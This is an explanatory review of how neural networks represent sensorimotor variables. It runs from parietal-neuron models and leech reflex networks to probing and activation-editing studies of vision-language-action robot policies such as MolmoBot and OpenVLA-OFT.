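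The cosine of $r+e$ is the same for 50° and −50°, but two more hidden units, $\sin r \cos e$ and $\cos r \sin e$, add up to $\sin(r+e)$, which distinguishes the two angles. An output unit tuned to any other direction $p$ needs only its own weights on the same hidden units, because $\cos(r+e-p) = \cos p \cos(r+e) + \sin p \sin(r+e)$. Four hidden units can therefore drive a hundred output units, with each hidden unit contributing to nearly all of them.

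### The parietal neurons and the network that resembled them

Gain modulation was first observed in monkeys. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, can often see normally but cannot reach accurately to what they see. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, part of this region. The experimenters found where on the retina a flash of light made a neuron respond most, then flashed the light at that same retinal location while the monkey looked in each of nine directions. One neuron responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. When the experimenters mapped responses across the retina at several eye positions, the peaks stayed at the same retinal locations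 and only their height changed.

They completed maps of this kind for 87 neurons. Eye position did not affect the response to the flash in 16 of them. In 55% of the rest, the response plotted against eye position formed roughly a tilted plane, rising as the eye moved in one direction. They never found a neuron that responded to one place relative to the head regardless of where the eyes pointed, and concluded that if area 7a represented head-centred location at all, it did so across many neurons.

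To test whether such a code could work, they trained a network, which they also described in *Nature* that year. Its inputs were a 10 × 10 grid of retinal units spaced 8° apart and four units for eye position. It had one hidden layer, with nine units in one simulation, and two or four output units whose activation rose or fell steadily with the target's direction relative to the head. Within about 1,000 training trials, its error was smaller than the spacing of the retinal grid. The hidden units had large, sometimes oddly shaped retinal fields. Eye position changed the strength of their responses but not the location of these fields, much as in the monkeys.

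Ordinary units add their inputs, so the multiplication has to come from the nonlinearity. These units used a *sigmoid*, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, which is nearly flat for very negative sums, rises through the middle and levels off near 1. At the low end $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\exp(z)$. If the retina contributes $a(r)$ to a unit's sum and the eye contributes $b(e)$, then

$$\sigma\big(a(r) + b(e)\big) \approx \exp(a(r)) \times \exp(b(e)),$$

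which is a product. For example, suppose a flash raises the sum from −5 to −4. The activation rises by 0.011. If the eye signal adds 1 to both sums, the same flash raises the activation by 0.029, about 2.6 times as much. Andersen and Zipser point out that in the middle of the sigmoid the two signals merely add, so the eye changes the unit's background activity but not its response to the flash. Near the top, a strong eye signal leaves little room for the flash to add anything.

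Part of the resemblance therefore follows from the wiring. Because the sigmoid always increases, whichever retinal place makes $a(r)$ largest gives the strongest response at every eye position. A first-layer unit in such a network cannot shift its preferred retinal place, even with random weights, and eye position will scale its response somewhat wherever the eye signal moves the unit along a curved part of the sigmoid. Training did change the shapes of the fields. The most complex fields, which had several equal peaks, looked like those of the untrained network, and the trained network seldom produced them.

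The task didn't require the hidden layer either. Zipser later wrote that he had used a more elaborate network than the task needed, and that the hidden units' properties surprised him. It makes sense that a simpler network would be enough when the outputs rise steadily with $r+e$, since a weighted sum can recover position from the retinal grid and add the eye signal to it. So gain modulation in a trained network doesn't show that the task needed it.

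### A leech that bends away from touch

A leech bends away when something presses on its skin. Four pressure-sensitive cells, each covering a quarter of the body wall, connect through a layer of interneurons to eight types of motor neuron. Biologists found nine types of interneuron involved in bending away from a touch on the back, most of which received substantial input from three or four of the pressure cells. These interneurons were also active during the other bends, when some of their effects on the muscles were wrong for the movement. The obvious design would instead have separate groups of interneurons for touches on the back, belly and sides.

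In *Neural Network Analysis of Distributed Representations of Dynamical Sensory-Motor Transformations*, Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski (1989) tested whether neurons like these could produce the right bends without specialised ones. Their network had four sensory units, ten hidden units and eight motor units. The motor units were connected to one another, so the network was not strictly feedforward. They fixed these connections at values measured in the animal and trained the rest to reproduce the strength and timing of recorded motor responses. After 6,000 to 10,000 passes through the training patterns, the network's output closely matched the recordings.

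The hidden units resembled the leech's interneurons. Each received three or four substantial inputs, affected most of the motor units, and was usually active in every form of the bend. The network produced correct movements by adding the effects of many hidden units, and the inappropriate effects cancelled out. Some hidden units responded quickly, some slowly and some both ways, as in the leech, although the training did not require this mix.

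Lockery and colleagues conclude that the model and the recordings support distributed representation. The network shows that such a population is sufficient for the sensorimotor transformation, but it doesn't rule out specialised interneurons in the leech, where biologists had yet to identify the rest of the circuit. Naming a unit after the movement during which it is active can still mislead, because most of these units are active during every movement.

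### Reaching in depth

The most detailed of these models adds depth. The two eyes see slightly different images, and this difference, called *disparity*, gives an object's distance relative to the point where the eyes converge. The angle between the two lines of sight, called *vergence*, gives the distance of that point. To reach for a target, an animal must turn this information about its hand and the target into an arm movement, and the same pair of images requires different movements depending on how the eyes and head are turned.

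In *Simulating the Cortical 3D Visuomotor Transformation of Reach Depth*, Blohm (2012) trained a network on 250,000 examples computed from an exact geometrical model of eyes, head and arm. The hand and the target each had a map of 253 units for retinal position and another of 67 units for disparity. Six units gave eye orientation, six gave head orientation, and one gave vergence, for 653 inputs in all. These fed 200 hidden units, which fed 125 "population output units". Three final units read out the movement from these 125 through fixed weights that Blohm calculated beforehand. The trained network missed by 4.56 cm on average (standard deviation 3.42 cm). It corrected almost perfectly for eye and head rotation, with corrections 0.985 times as large as the geometry required.

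Blohm then mapped each unit's response to places on the retina at different vergence angles, holding the other inputs constant. The hidden units' responses grew or shrank with vergence, but almost none of the units shifted their preferred location. The output units' preferred locations shifted by widely varying amounts. Blohm found the same contrast when he changed the depth of the hand or the target, and when he mapped preferred disparities instead of retinal places. As with Zipser's network, the lack of shifts in the hidden layer follows from its position directly after the inputs, but the wide spread of shifts in the next layer doesn't follow from that layer's position.

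It is less clear where the network compares hand and target. If a unit represented the movement from hand to target, changing the target's depth and changing the hand's depth should shift its preferred retinal location in opposite directions, so the two shifts would be negatively correlated across units. Blohm found no significant correlation in either layer, and suggests that single units treat hand and target independently, though the population might still represent the movement. Preferred disparities were significantly correlated among the output units, but very weakly (R² = 0.05).

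A second test, in which Blohm varied hand distance and target distance together and looked at how each unit's activity changed, showed a clearer division of labour. Most hidden units' activity depended mainly on one of the two distances, while most output units' activity depended on the difference between them, which is how far the hand has to move in depth. The wiring doesn't force this separation in the hidden layer, because every hidden unit receives both signals and could mix them. The two tests measure different things, since a unit's activity can depend on the difference between two distances even if its preferred place on the retina doesn't move with that difference.

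Blohm's network also converted distances relative to the point of fixation directly into the movement, through units with intermediate codes that matched neither. A human designer might have first computed the absolute distances of the hand and the target from the body and then subtracted one from the other. Some output units did track absolute distance, which Blohm regards as a by-product.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the output layer. The fixed read-out assumes that each output unit is tuned to a direction of movement, and Blohm acknowledges that this may have encouraged such tuning. The sharp contrast between the layers may also reflect how few there are. He would expect a more gradual change with more hidden layers, which matters for robot policies with dozens of them. The number of units mattered less, as networks with 9 to 100 hidden units gave qualitatively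 the same results.

### Adding a landmark

In all these models, the visual world is a dot, or at most a hand and a target. *Integration of allocentric and egocentric visual information* (Abedi Khoozani, Bharmauria and colleagues, 2022) replaced the dot with an image. In the task, a monkey briefly sees a target next to two crossing lines, then sees only the lines, and must look to where the target was. On some trials, the experimenters moved the lines by 8° between the two views, and the monkeys' gaze shifted with them by about a third of that distance. So the target's position relative to the lines influenced the eye movement, even though its position relative to the eye would have been enough to guide it.

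Their model processes the two images with fixed filters that imitate early visual cortex, adds the initial direction of gaze, and passes everything through 100 hidden units to a population of output units. They trained it on tens of thousands of eye movements from each of two monkeys. On trials held back from training, it accounted for 80% of the variation in where one monkey looked and 75% for the other. The landmark's weight in the network's output ranged from 0.24 to 0.32, where 0 means no influence and 1 means that gaze moves as far as the lines do.

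Then they withheld the second image, so the network had no information that the lines had moved. It still fitted the monkeys' gaze about as well, at 75%, but the landmark's weight fell to between 0.04 and 0.14. The target's position accounts for most of where a monkey looks, so a network can fit gaze well overall while capturing almost none of the landmark's influence.

The landmark's influence was distributed across the output units. Of the 48 that were reliably tuned to location, about two thirds were best described as coding the upcoming gaze direction relative to the eye, and only a few as coding the landmark. A finer analysis showed that the landmark also affected the others. On average, their tuning had shifted 21% of the way from the target's true position to where the target would have been had it moved with the landmark. A search for units that coded the landmark would have missed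 nearly all of this influence. Neurons in the monkeys' frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, showed a similar shift of 29%. The output units resembled the neurons that fire only around the movement, but not those that also respond to the visual stimulus.

### Networks that do learn local codes

So far the evidence favours the view that units share the transformation, but all of it comes from models built to explain neurons whose coding already looked distributed. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, object that belief in distributed codes had become so strong that few researchers checked single units. They carried out what they call the first systematic survey.

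Gale and colleagues created artificial data in which each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros belonging to one of ten categories. Each category had its own block of 50 positions that were always ones, and the remaining positions were random. The network had one hidden layer and had to produce a 50-digit code for the category. They counted a hidden unit as a *local code* if its activations for all members of one category were at least 0.05 above, or at least 0.05 below, all its activations for other inputs. They could test this on every input the network had learned, which nobody can do with a neuron in a living brain.

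Every network reached 100% accuracy, and usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local codes. A local code can arise because one weighted sum is enough to recognise a category. A unit that adds up the 50 positions of a category's block gets 50 for every member and, if a third of the random digits are ones, about 17 for anything else.

This refutes the claim that single units in trained networks never have a simple interpretation, but the other units in the layer may also have carried the categories. The test also suits categories, such as "gripper closed", better than most sensorimotor variables, because it compares members of a category with non-members. Elbow angle is continuous, so the closest equivalent would be a unit whose activation depends only on that angle.

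### What pushes a network towards shared or dedicated units

In the survey, the number of local codes rose as the hidden layer got wider, peaked at about 1,000 units, and then fell. Gale and colleagues suggest that dedicated units use limited capacity efficiently, which matters less in a very wide layer. Local codes were also more common when each category had fewer examples, and much more common when the random part of the input contained few 1s, so that the block stood out.

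Noise in the input, by contrast, made local codes rarer. When Gale and colleagues randomly deleted 1s from the category's block, local codes had almost disappeared by about 40% deletion. Without a feature that all members share, a single sum no longer separates the category. Local codes were also very rare in the hidden layer when the network had to answer by switching on one of ten output units, perhaps because the outputs already supplied local codes.

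*Dropout* is noise inside the network. At each training step a random share of a layer's units is switched off, which discourages reliance on any particular one. One might expect this to favour distributed codes, but heavy dropout did the reverse:

| Share of units dropped in training | Local codes, mean | Local codes, fewest to most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
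| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

Gale and colleagues reason that with 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a local code is intact four times out of five and can be protected by copies. The average loss is the same, so the advantage must come from the copies. At 90% dropout, there were about seven copies per category. Dropout would still turn off all seven at once about 48% of the time ($0.9^7$), so the network presumably relied on other units as well. In the terms used earlier, the categories had become both concentrated and redundant.

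Another pressure is toward *sparse activity*, in which only a few hidden units are active for any one input. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* (Testolin, De Filippo De Grazia and Zorzi, 2017) studied it in networks that received a target's position on the retina and the positions of the eye and of an effector such as the hand. The networks first learned to reproduce their inputs, and a linear read-out then had to compute the target's position relative to the effector.

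In feedforward networks of this type, called autoencoders, about 60% of the hidden units were scaled (gain-modulated) by both eye and effector position under strong pressure towards sparse activity. As the pressure eased, this scaling gradually disappeared from most units. In restricted Boltzmann machines, which have two-way connections and units that switch on at random, between 40% and 50% of the units were scaled by both signals regardless of the pressure. At the best setting, the read-out error was about 0.9° in the autoencoders and 1.3° in the Boltzmann machines, and both solved the task except at extreme settings. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of how many units are gain-modulated. In the autoencoders, sparse activity produced more units that mixed several signals, so it does not imply that each unit has a single job.

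In *superposition*, variables outnumber units, so variables must share units. Suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, must carry three quantities $a$, $b$ and $c$ that are never negative. Each quantity can have its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120° from the other two. Reading along $a$'s direction gives $a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$, and a ReLU then sets negative results to zero. $b$ and $c$ are read the same way.

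| True values of $a, b, c$ | Values read out |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The read-out is perfect when only one quantity is present and gets worse when several are present at once. In the last row, the layer's activations are the same as if all three quantities were zero. Superposition therefore suits variables that are usually absent. Contact force might be one, because it is zero for most of a reach. Joint angles and target position are always present, so a controller would probably gain less from superimposing them.

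Psychologists use a confusingly similar term, the "superposition catastrophe", for the ambiguity that results when a network must hold several items at once and their patterns blend. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained to hold several items at once learned local codes. They may have done so because, as the last row of the table shows, variables that often occur together are easily confused when they share units, and separate units avoid this.

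### What a resemblance to neurons is worth

Andersen and Zipser found the similarity between their hidden units and the recorded neurons so striking that they suggested the brain uses the same algorithm the network had learned. Later work gives reasons to be more cautious about that conclusion.

Different training methods lead to similar units. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan used a form of reinforcement learning instead of back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights by sending errors backwards through it. The resulting network behaved like the original and like the neurons in area 7a, so we can't tell from the resemblance how the brain learned its solution.

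The match was also partial and depended on the modellers' choices. Zipser estimates that the hidden units account in detail for about half the neurons in the area. The network never produced units like the 22% of recorded cells whose response peaked at an intermediate eye position. In the other cells, background activity and the response to a flash changed with eye position in three different combinations. Andersen and Zipser needed three versions of the network to produce all three combinations in large numbers, one with trained thresholds, one with fixed thresholds and one with tuned output units.

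Later evidence has also weakened their view that head-centred location exists only across a population. *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas* (2013) lists three parietal areas in which later experiments found single neurons with head-centred responses, but York University's course page *Neural Mechanisms for Reference Frame Transformations* counts only one of the three as consistently confirmed. This disagreement affects how to interpret the network's output units. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates* (2023) reports that Zipser and Andersen argued that the output units need no counterpart in the brain, because gain-modulated neurons could drive movement directly, and that a rival model identifies the output units with real head-centred neurons.

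Timing is another difficulty, because these networks receive the correct eye position with every input, whereas the brain may not. *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping* (2016) cites recordings in which gain modulation did not reflect the new eye position until about 150 milliseconds after an eye movement, too late to guide a second movement made soon after the first. But it also cites a study that extracted eye position from neurons before the movement, so whether the signal arrives in time is unsettled.

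None of this affects what we can learn about the networks themselves, which is what matters for artificial controllers. A finding on York University's page applies to both. In models trained on the full three-dimensional problem, the same unit has different properties depending on the test. Mapping its response to stimuli reveals the coordinates of the input, and stimulating it artificially reveals the coordinates of the output. Unit 1 in the two-angle example also behaves this way. It responds most to targets at the centre of gaze, but adding 0.1 to its activation when $r$ is 30° and $e$ is 20° moves the read-out from 50° to about 42°, closer to straight ahead of the *head*.

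## At which layers, and in how many dimensions, do robot policies hold position, distance and grip?

Blohm expected the sharp contrast between the two layers of his reaching network to become more gradual in a network with more layers. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* tracks seven variables through the 36 layers of MolmoBot's backbone and the 36 layers of its action expert. The variables are gripper position, target position, the distance between the two, contact, task phase, wrist orientation and gripper opening.

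### Moving the arm or the object alone

In the simulator, the experimenters could move one thing and leave the rest of the scene in place. To place the arm, they picked random points in a box in front of the robot, 20 to 60 cm ahead and 5 to 40 cm above the object's resting height. They computed joint angles that would put the gripper at each point, and kept a pose only if the gripper came within 1.5 cm of the point and the arm didn't pass through anything. They also discarded combinations in which the gripper was within 12 cm of the object, so the data cover little of the last moments before a grasp. The policy received only images taken after the move.

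For distance, they made a second set of recordings in which they moved only the object, placing it in up to 16 positions in each of 906 scenes. They added more placements close to the hand. For wrist orientation, they used a *sweep*, turning one joint in small steps while keeping every other joint fixed.

Sweeping a variable can reveal that the activations move through more dimensions than a probe needs to read it. Suppose three units have the activations $t$, $\cos t$ and $\sin t$. A probe can read $t$ perfectly from the first unit alone, so it needs only one dimension. But as $t$ grows, the activations trace a helix, which spans three.

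### When each position becomes readable

The layers in this table count from 0.

| Variable | Backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | From the first layer, best at layer 20 | Nearly exact at every layer |
| Target position | On instruction and final tokens from about layer 12, best at layers 18–21 | From layer 18 |
| Task phase (accuracy, chance 0.25) | 0.86 at layer 31, image tokens | 0.92 at layer 24 |
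| Wrist orientation (R²) | At most 0.31, at layer 20 | 0.87 at layer 9 |

A probe can read the gripper's position from the backbone's first layer, even though the backbone receives no joint readings. A separate vision encoder processes the images before they reach the backbone, which helps explain why the position is readable so early.

The target's position becomes decodable at later layers. On the instruction tokens and the final token, R² within a scene stays at or below zero until layer 12, then climbs to its peak between layers 18 and 21. Activations averaged over the image tokens carry little information about the target's position at any layer. A plausible reason is that the image shows several objects and only the instruction identifies the target, so the backbone must first combine the two. This would also explain the action expert's delay, since it cannot read an already computed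 target position from the backbone until the layer at the same depth contains one.

A probe applied to one image token at a time can detect whether an object that the instruction doesn't name is visible in that patch. But a probe for position on the table, fitted to all visible objects, did not follow the target when it moved within a scene, while a probe fitted to the target alone did, for the fixed camera. The experimenters conclude that the backbone keeps the target's position but no map of the workspace. Their probes were linear, so the backbone may still hold a map that they could not detect.

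### Three dimensions for a position

A probe predicted the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target's with 0.75, using the best layer and tokens for each. The experimenters then restricted each probe's predictions to one, two or three dimensions. The scores rose sharply up to three dimensions, which the experimenters describe as necessary and sufficient.

Much of this follows from how the probe works. A linear probe with three outputs has one direction per coordinate, so it cannot use a fourth dimension, and no linear readout can recover three independently varying coordinates from two numbers. For the target, even the third coordinate, height, varies only from scene to scene. The rest of the layer may also hold information about position, even when the three-dimensional readout is good. Ruling this out would require repeatedly removing the probe's directions, which the experimenters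 did for distance.

The layout within the three dimensions is more informative. The experimenters took pairs of states that differed only in the gripper's position or only in the object's position, and compared the displacement in the room with the displacement of the activations. They also moved the gripper and the object along straight lines, and the activations followed nearly straight paths. This is expected when a linear probe is accurate, because projecting the activations onto the probe's directions only re-mixes its three predictions. But a probe can be accurate even if the scale differs between directions. In the backbone, a rotation with the same scaling in every direction fitted well, so a 10 cm step changes the activations by about the same amount whichever way the gripper moves.

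The action expert holds the gripper's position more accurately (R² of 0.998 at layer 12, with an error of 1.1 cm) but distorts it, producing what the experimenters describe as a stretched copy of the room. A general linear map predicted the displacements there with a relative error of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for rotation with uniform scaling.

### Two codes for one distance

A distance error of a few centimetres is harmless while a robot approaches an object but can ruin the grasp. The experimenters suspected that one direction with limited numerical precision could not serve both stages, so they split the states at 15 cm and fitted a probe to each range. At layer 21 of the backbone, the near probe had an error of about 1.3 cm, and the far probe, which covered 15 to 70 cm, had an error of about 3.6 cm.

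They then removed 32 directions that carried far distances, using the repeated removal described earlier. R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while R² for near distances was still 0.71. Removing the near directions likewise destroyed the near readout but spared the far one. The "two codes" therefore correspond to two ranges of distance, each of which may occupy several dimensions.

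A second test compared directions. One probe learned distances with every value below 15 cm raised to 15, and another learned them with every value above 15 cm lowered to 15. Each worked in its own range (R² of 0.81 for far and 0.70 for near) and was useless outside it. The cosine between their directions was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But the same probe fitted twice, on different houses, gave directions with a cosine of only about 0.23. The data apparently leave each direction poorly determined, which weakens the evidence that the two directions differ. However, on artificial activations that held distance along one direction, the two probes were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95. The removal test is also less affected by this problem because it removes many directions and measures what remains.

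The near code appears to be distinct from signals for position and contact. Among near states, the gripper's position did not predict the distance, and less than 3% of the near direction lay in the subspaces for gripper and target position. The near probe was also just as accurate when the object touched only the surface under it, so it was not simply detecting contact.

The reason for the two codes is less certain. The experimenters attribute them to limited precision, which fits the result, but they did not vary the precision to test this. The activations could instead follow a single curve with a sharp bend near 15 cm, which would also give different directions in activation space on either side of the bend. The images may matter too, since an object near the hand looks very different to the wrist camera from one half a metre away. The direction from gripper to target does not show the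 same split. A single probe read it at all ranges with a median error of 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for always guessing the average direction.

### Contact and task phase

For contact, the single direction that best separates touching from not touching classified 91.3% of held-out states correctly at layer 24 of the backbone, using activations averaged over the text tokens. Always giving the more common answer would score 65%. The earlier tests, which moved the object in or out of the gripper at unusual moments, make it unlikely that this direction merely reflects the task's schedule.

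The layer at which contact becomes readable depends on the token. The wrist camera's tokens carry this information from the first layer, while the fixed camera's tokens and the text tokens reach a similar level only in the middle layers. By layer 24, contact is readable from patches across the whole image, including those that don't show the fingers. A single direction can thus separate contact from no contact even though hundreds of tokens each carry the information.

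Task phase (reaching, grasping, transporting or placing) is easiest to read from the action expert. It can also be read from the backbone's image tokens, although the largest component of their variation, 78% of the total, follows which scene the robot is in. A variable can evidently matter for control while accounting for little of a layer's activity.

The pauses described earlier changed the phase decoded by a probe as well as the gripper commands. The experimenters gave the policy the current image twice, instead of the current image and an earlier one, so that the arm seemed to have stopped. Pauses during a reach shifted the decoded phase towards grasping, while pauses just before a release were mostly still decoded as placing.

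### An open arc for the wrist

When the experimenters swept MolmoBot's wrist joint from one end of its range to the other, the activations at layer 9 of the action expert traced an open arc. The joint stops at 172.8° in either direction, so the two end poses differ by only 14°, yet the ends of the arc lay far apart. A circle would be a natural code for a joint that could spin freely, since it would return to the same orientation after 360°.

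The experimenters attribute the arc to the joint's physical limits, but it may be due more to the input format. The action expert receives the angle as a plain number, from about −173 at one end of the joint's range to +173 at the other. The experimenters also overrode the limit in the simulator and drove the joint through full turns. After each turn, the images were identical to those at the start, and the backbone's activations returned exactly to their starting values. The action expert's activations did not, because the joint reading had changed by 360°. If the engineers had supplied the sine and cosine of the angle instead, the action expert would have received the same input after every turn.

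The experimenters also probed the hand's full orientation, which they described with six numbers. Two dimensions recovered most of what the probe could predict, and three recovered nearly all of it. This count is more informative than the one for position, because a probe with six outputs could have used up to six dimensions.

### Edits to an estimate and edits to a command

The experimenters also edited two of the variables, the wrist angle and the gripper's opening. On an arc, no fixed vector advances the angle from every starting point, so they trained a small network to map the activations onto a circle and back. To write a false angle, they rotated the point on the circle, mapped it back, and added the resulting difference to the action expert's activations at layer 9. For each degree of false angle, the next chunk of movement turned the wrist 0.33° (± 0.08°) in the opposite direction,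 which is the compensation effect described earlier.

For the gripper, an optimiser searched for a vector of 768 numbers that, when added at layer 32, flipped the gripper command and kept the arm's joints still. The vectors it found for different states were similar, and a single direction accounted for about 70% of their variance. At this layer, the vectors for closing pointed from the cluster of open-gripper activations towards the closed-gripper cluster, and the vectors for opening pointed the opposite way. The main direction also decoded the gripper command nearly as well as the whole layer did. But adding this direction alone also moved the arm's joints, and preventing that took several more dimensions.

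A small model shows why a probe can give the same score in both cases. Suppose a policy turns the wrist by a fixed share $k$ of the remaining gap between its goal $g$ and its estimate of the current angle $\hat\theta$:

$$v = k\,(g - \hat\theta).$$

If $g$ stays the same throughout the recordings, $v$ and $\hat\theta$ are linear functions of each other, so a unit that carries either the estimate or the command gives an R² of 1 for both the angle and the command. Editing the unit shows which one it carries, because adding 10° to the estimate changes the commanded turn by $-10k$ degrees, or about −3.3° if $k$ is a third, while adding 10° to the command changes it by +10°.

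The model fits a single edit but not a lasting one. Under the model, if the false 10° persists, the wrist should be off by $-10\,(1-(1-k)^n)$ degrees after $n$ chunks, or about −8° after four. MolmoBot's wrist turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle over four chunks, which is more than it would turn if it closed a fixed share $k$ of the gap in each chunk.

The comparison between wrist and gripper is also limited because the two edits use different methods, and the search for gripper edits accepts only vectors that change the command. Applying both methods to both variables would show how much of the contrast comes from the variables rather than the methods. The experimenters also measured the effect of the gripper edits from the computed chunk, without running it on the arm.

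A result from the backbone supports the same point about probes and doesn't depend on this contrast. A probe could read the gripper command there with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20. The command was still readable at layer 28, but by then the same kind of search flipped it no more often than a control edit did.

### The same analyses on real robots

These experiments all took place in simulation. Where possible, they were repeated on DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, with MolmoBot and two other VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. Real recordings don't include the objects' true positions, so the repeats focus on gripper position, wrist orientation, the gripper command and, as a substitute for distance, how far the gripper is from where it will later close.

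Gripper position could be read from all three models with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92, and wrist orientation less accurately, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.69. Near and far distances again spread along different directions, more clearly in the other two models than in MolmoBot. In π0.5 and MolmoAct2, a single direction flipped the gripper command in 94–96% of attempts. That direction accounted for 59% of the variance among the edits in π0.5 but only 31% in MolmoAct2, so grip is further from one-dimensional in MolmoAct2. In the same two models, the experimenters could also distinguish the four task phases during real episodes, using labels based on the gripper's opening.

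The evidence for distance and the wrist is weaker than in simulation. Nobody moved the object independently in these recordings, so a short distance always means the grasp is about to happen, and the near code may partly reflect timing. In π0.5's action expert, the wrist's arc appeared only when the experimenters fixed the random noise from which the policy generates its movement and read the activations partway through generation. They also compared the models' codes directly and found them similar, but acknowledge that some of this similarity comes from fitting every model's probes to the same labels.

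### A policy in which object position fades with depth

Another policy has a different profile. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, probed OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA in which a small output network turns the language model's final activations on special action tokens into movements. Their probe predicts the positions of the objects that matter for the task. They compared four ways of reducing a layer's many tokens to one list of numbers, and these are their R² values for four of the six layers they tested:

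| Tokens given to the probe | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid of image tokens | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| Average of image tokens | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Final token | 0.815 | 0.856 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Average of instruction tokens | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.914 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial information peaks in shallow to middle layers and then fades in later layers, which process meaning and action. The grid supports this, though layer 8 was the shallowest they tested, so the peak may be earlier. But in the final token and the instruction tokens, spatial information peaks at layer 20, much as it does in MolmoBot. Those two rows alone would suggest that the network works out object positions in its middle layers.

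The high scores need careful interpretation. The probe is itself a network with four hidden layers, so it may do some of the computing. It predicts the positions of several objects at once, and the scoring pairs each prediction with the true position that gives the best overall match, which can raise the scores. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether they held out whole rollouts for testing or only individual moments.

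They built the probe to catch failures. In 300 episodes with rearranged objects, they compared its estimate of the target's position with the place where the gripper first closed. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the gripper closed 34.9 cm from the target on average, while the probe's error was 10.4 cm in their table and 12.4 cm in their text. They infer that the network still encodes the position but fails to turn it into the right movement. The gap between the two errors makes this plausible, but the internal estimate was also worse in failed episodes, with at least three times the error. A system that used the probe to redirect failing grasps raised the success rate on a benchmark of disturbed scenes from 69.6% to 74.1%.

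### Why the profiles disagree

How researchers combine tokens accounts for part of the disagreement. Suppose the image has $n$ patches and the activation on patch $j$ is a fixed code for its place, $p_j$, plus a vector $c$ if the patch contains the mug. If the mug is in patch 3, the average over all patches is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j + \frac{c}{n},$$

and it is exactly the same if the mug is in patch 7. The grid of tokens gives the mug's place away, while the average contains nothing about it. The average becomes informative only after some layer has written the mug's coordinates into the activations themselves. A grid can therefore score highest early and an average later, with no change in the network. The grid also offers the probe 16 times as many numbers to start from. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) keeps the object's name, each camera, the robot's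 state and the action tokens apart at every layer, so that each has its own profile.

Probe results also depend on whether the score corrects for scene recognition. MolmoBot's profile for the target counts only movement within a scene, so a probe gains nothing from recognising the scene. ProbeAct does not make this correction. If an average over image tokens identifies the scene, it already narrows down where the objects are, which may be why the average does well in ProbeAct and poorly in MolmoBot.

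A policy's architecture determines where sensor readings enter the network and where movement commands leave it. MolmoBot's joint readings go straight to the action expert, so the wrist angle is represented strongly there and only weakly in the backbone. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) finds a similar division across several VLAs, with the robot's changing state in the action pathway and the goal in the backbone. In OpenVLA-OFT, a single stack of layers handles both.

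Training can also change how a probe's score varies across layers. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares an image-and-text model with a version trained further to control a robot, and probes both for depth (the distance to each part of the image). In the original model, the depth score (higher is better) starts at about 0.71, dips to 0.66 near layer 8 and peaks at 0.76 in the final layers. In the last layer, it is 0.752 before robot training and 0.506 after. Deep networks of this kind therefore do not all show the decline seen towards the end of a VLA.

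Studies that report only the best layer leave out these details, but they allow comparisons between models. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes the highest score across layers and finds the robot's position readable in every model and dataset it tests, with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. The R² for orientation ranges from 0.53 to 0.99, and commanded movements score well below the corresponding states. Scores for these commands differ more between simulated and real data than between any two architectures.

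### Reading what a movement will do

The probes described so far decode the current state. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear function of a policy's activations can also predict the effect of a movement. They used activations from OpenVLA-OFT's last layer at the action tokens, in a single task where the robot puts two mugs on two plates. For each of 404 moments, they ran 32 different action chunks, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one.

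One of their models predicts how far a mug will move as a weighted sum of the activations $z$ plus a weighted sum of a summary $s$ of the chunk:

$$\Delta = a^\top z + b^\top s.$$

Here a given chunk has the same effect in every state, which can't be right, since raising the hand lifts the mug only if the gripper is holding it. The alternative multiplies the two,

$$\Delta = z^\top L\, s,$$

where $L$ is a matrix of weights, so the activations set how much each part of the movement counts. On held-out episodes the sum reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.95 for the mugs' coordinates, and the product reached 0.90 to 0.98. Replacing the linear readout with a neural network added at most about 0.03.

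This last figure suggests that linear probes miss little, but it covers only the *change* that a chunk causes, in the last layer, for one task. It doesn't show that ProbeAct's nonlinear probe was unnecessary, because that probe read objects' current positions from image tokens at other layers.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. But the layer may encode only whether the gripper is holding the mug. A researcher could then predict the lift by supplying the movement and multiplying it by this grip signal, even though the policy itself had predicted nothing.

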